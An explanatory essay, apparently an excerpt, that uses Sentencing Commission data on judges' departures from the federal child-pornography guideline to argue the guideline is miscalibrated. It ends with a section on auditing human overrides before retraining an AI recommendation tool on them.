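When most people depart from the same recommendation, the recommendation may be wrong. The federal sentencing guideline for possessing, receiving or distributing child pornography, §2G2.2, is a well-documented example. Judges sentenced within its range in 540 of 1,429 cases in fiscal year 2025. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's figures allow a comparison with two guidelines that judges apply more often.

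| Guideline | Cases | Within range | Departures for cooperation or early disposition | Variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child pornography, §2G2.2 | 1,429 | 38% | 2% | 57% |
| Drug trafficking, §2D1.1 | 15,944 | 29% | 24% | 43% |
| Illegal entry, §2L1.2 | 18,200 | 71% | 12% | 15% |

Judges stay within the drug guideline even less often, but about a quarter of drug defendants get a lower sentence for helping prosecutors or pleading guilty early. Those departures are weak evidence that the range itself is too high. Such departures are rare under §2G2.2, so the high rate of variances there is better evidence that people object to the range.

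According to the Commission's 2021 report, this guideline adds offense levels for features that once marked the more serious cases, such as using a computer or having at least 600 images. By fiscal year 2019, more than 95 percent of cases involved a computer, 77 percent met the 600-image threshold, and the median case involved 4,265 images. Four such features, which together add 13 levels, applied in the vast majority of cases, so they raised the range for nearly everyone and no longer separated serious offenders from others. Between 2005 and 2019, the average guideline minimum rose from 98 to 136 months, while the average sentence rose only from 91 to 103.

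The pattern of departures also indicates what the guideline leaves out. Judges stayed within the range for 44 percent of offenders who had also engaged in sexual abuse or similar conduct, but for only 16 percent of those who had neither done so nor taken part in an online community devoted to such material. The average sentences for the two groups were 134 and 71 months, respectively. Judges evidently gave weight to a distinction that the guideline did not adequately make. Lowering every range by the same amount would make judges depart less often but still leave that distinction out.

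Leaving the correction to individual judges produced large differences in sentences. The Commission found 119 possession offenders with the same guideline calculation whose sentences ranged from probation to 228 months. In an opinion published by FindLaw, a federal judge observed that applying this guideline mechanically could also create the disparity that guidelines exist to prevent, because 55.6 percent of these offenders received downward variances in fiscal year 2022.

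The Commission treated the departures as a sign that judges found the guideline too severe. In 2012 it asked Congress for authority to change the parts that Congress had dictated, and proposed basing sentences on the content of the collection, the offender's involvement with others and any abusive conduct. By 2021 Congress had not acted. The share of sentences within the range has risen from 30 percent in 2019 to 38 percent, but new judges or different cases could have caused the rise, so it does not establish that the recommendation has improved.

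Frequent departures are evidence of disagreement, which can have several causes. For example, Congress may want longer sentences than judges do. Average sentences can also overstate how much judges disagree with a guideline. The Sentencing Project (2026), which commented on proposed amendments, points out that sentences for methamphetamine mixture averaged 83 months against a guideline minimum of 116, and calls this "clear feedback from the judiciary". Part of the gap may come from reductions for cooperation, which judges grant whether or not they think the range is too long. The Commission would get better evidence from cases in which the defendant did not cooperate and the judge recorded a disagreement with the guideline.

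Federal law directs the Commission to review and revise its guidelines periodically. According to Baron-Evans and Stith, the Commission spent the years when the guidelines were binding eliminating reasoned departures instead of learning from them as Congress had intended, and its rulemaking improved only after *Booker*. Binding rules make this learning harder, because a judge who follows a range despite thinking it wrong leaves the same record as one who agrees with it.

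Recent changes have been cautious. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026) sets out the amendments that the Commission sent to Congress in April 2026, one of which deletes 26 offense characteristics that had not applied to anyone in five years. The Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* projects no effect on sentences. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the package omitted several more ambitious proposals, including a new table for financial losses in economic crimes. Like a characteristic that applies to nobody, one that applies to 95 percent of offenders is nearly useless for telling cases apart, but it also lengthens sentences.

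### Retraining an AI system on overrides

The developers of an AI system can respond to departures much faster than the Commission can. The simplest method is to train the next version of the model to reproduce the final human decisions. This works badly if most overrides are mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff override 100, correcting 40 errors and creating 60. The final decisions then contain 120 errors, so the new model would be trained on answers that are less accurate than the old model's own recommendations.

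The harm to the new model depends on the pattern of the errors. Random errors tend to average out over a large number of cases, but if staff share a mistaken belief, the model learns it as a rule. A model trained on the decisions of the weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, would overrate the risk of defendants from other states and recommend detention for them more often. The judges would then depart from its recommendations less often, and the developers might conclude that the tool had improved when it had only learned the judges' mistake.

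Correct overrides can also be hard to learn from. When a person overrides a recommendation because of information that isn't in the file, the model receives two files with the same recorded facts but opposite answers. That is probably why the algorithm that Angelova and colleagues trained to imitate judges performed worse than the stronger judges. A tool retrained on its users' decisions would probably have the same limit.

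A safer approach is to investigate overrides before training on them. In the example above, suppose auditors review the 100 overrides blind and confirm 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. They pass 36 good overrides and 12 bad ones, so 75 percent of the remaining examples are right instead of 40 percent. The developers also need audited examples of recommendations that staff followed, or the next version will keep every error that nobody noticed. Where outcomes are available, they are better training data than anyone's decision.

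If overseers keep citing the same unrecorded fact in confirmed overrides, the developers can add a field for it so that the system can take it into account, much as the Commission wanted to add abusive conduct to its guideline. Before replacing the old version everywhere, the organization can assign cases at random to the old and new versions and compare the results. The formula for n also applies to this comparison. If the new version reduces the error rate of final decisions from 20 to 18 percent, the organization will need about 6,000 cases under each version to detect the improvement reliably.
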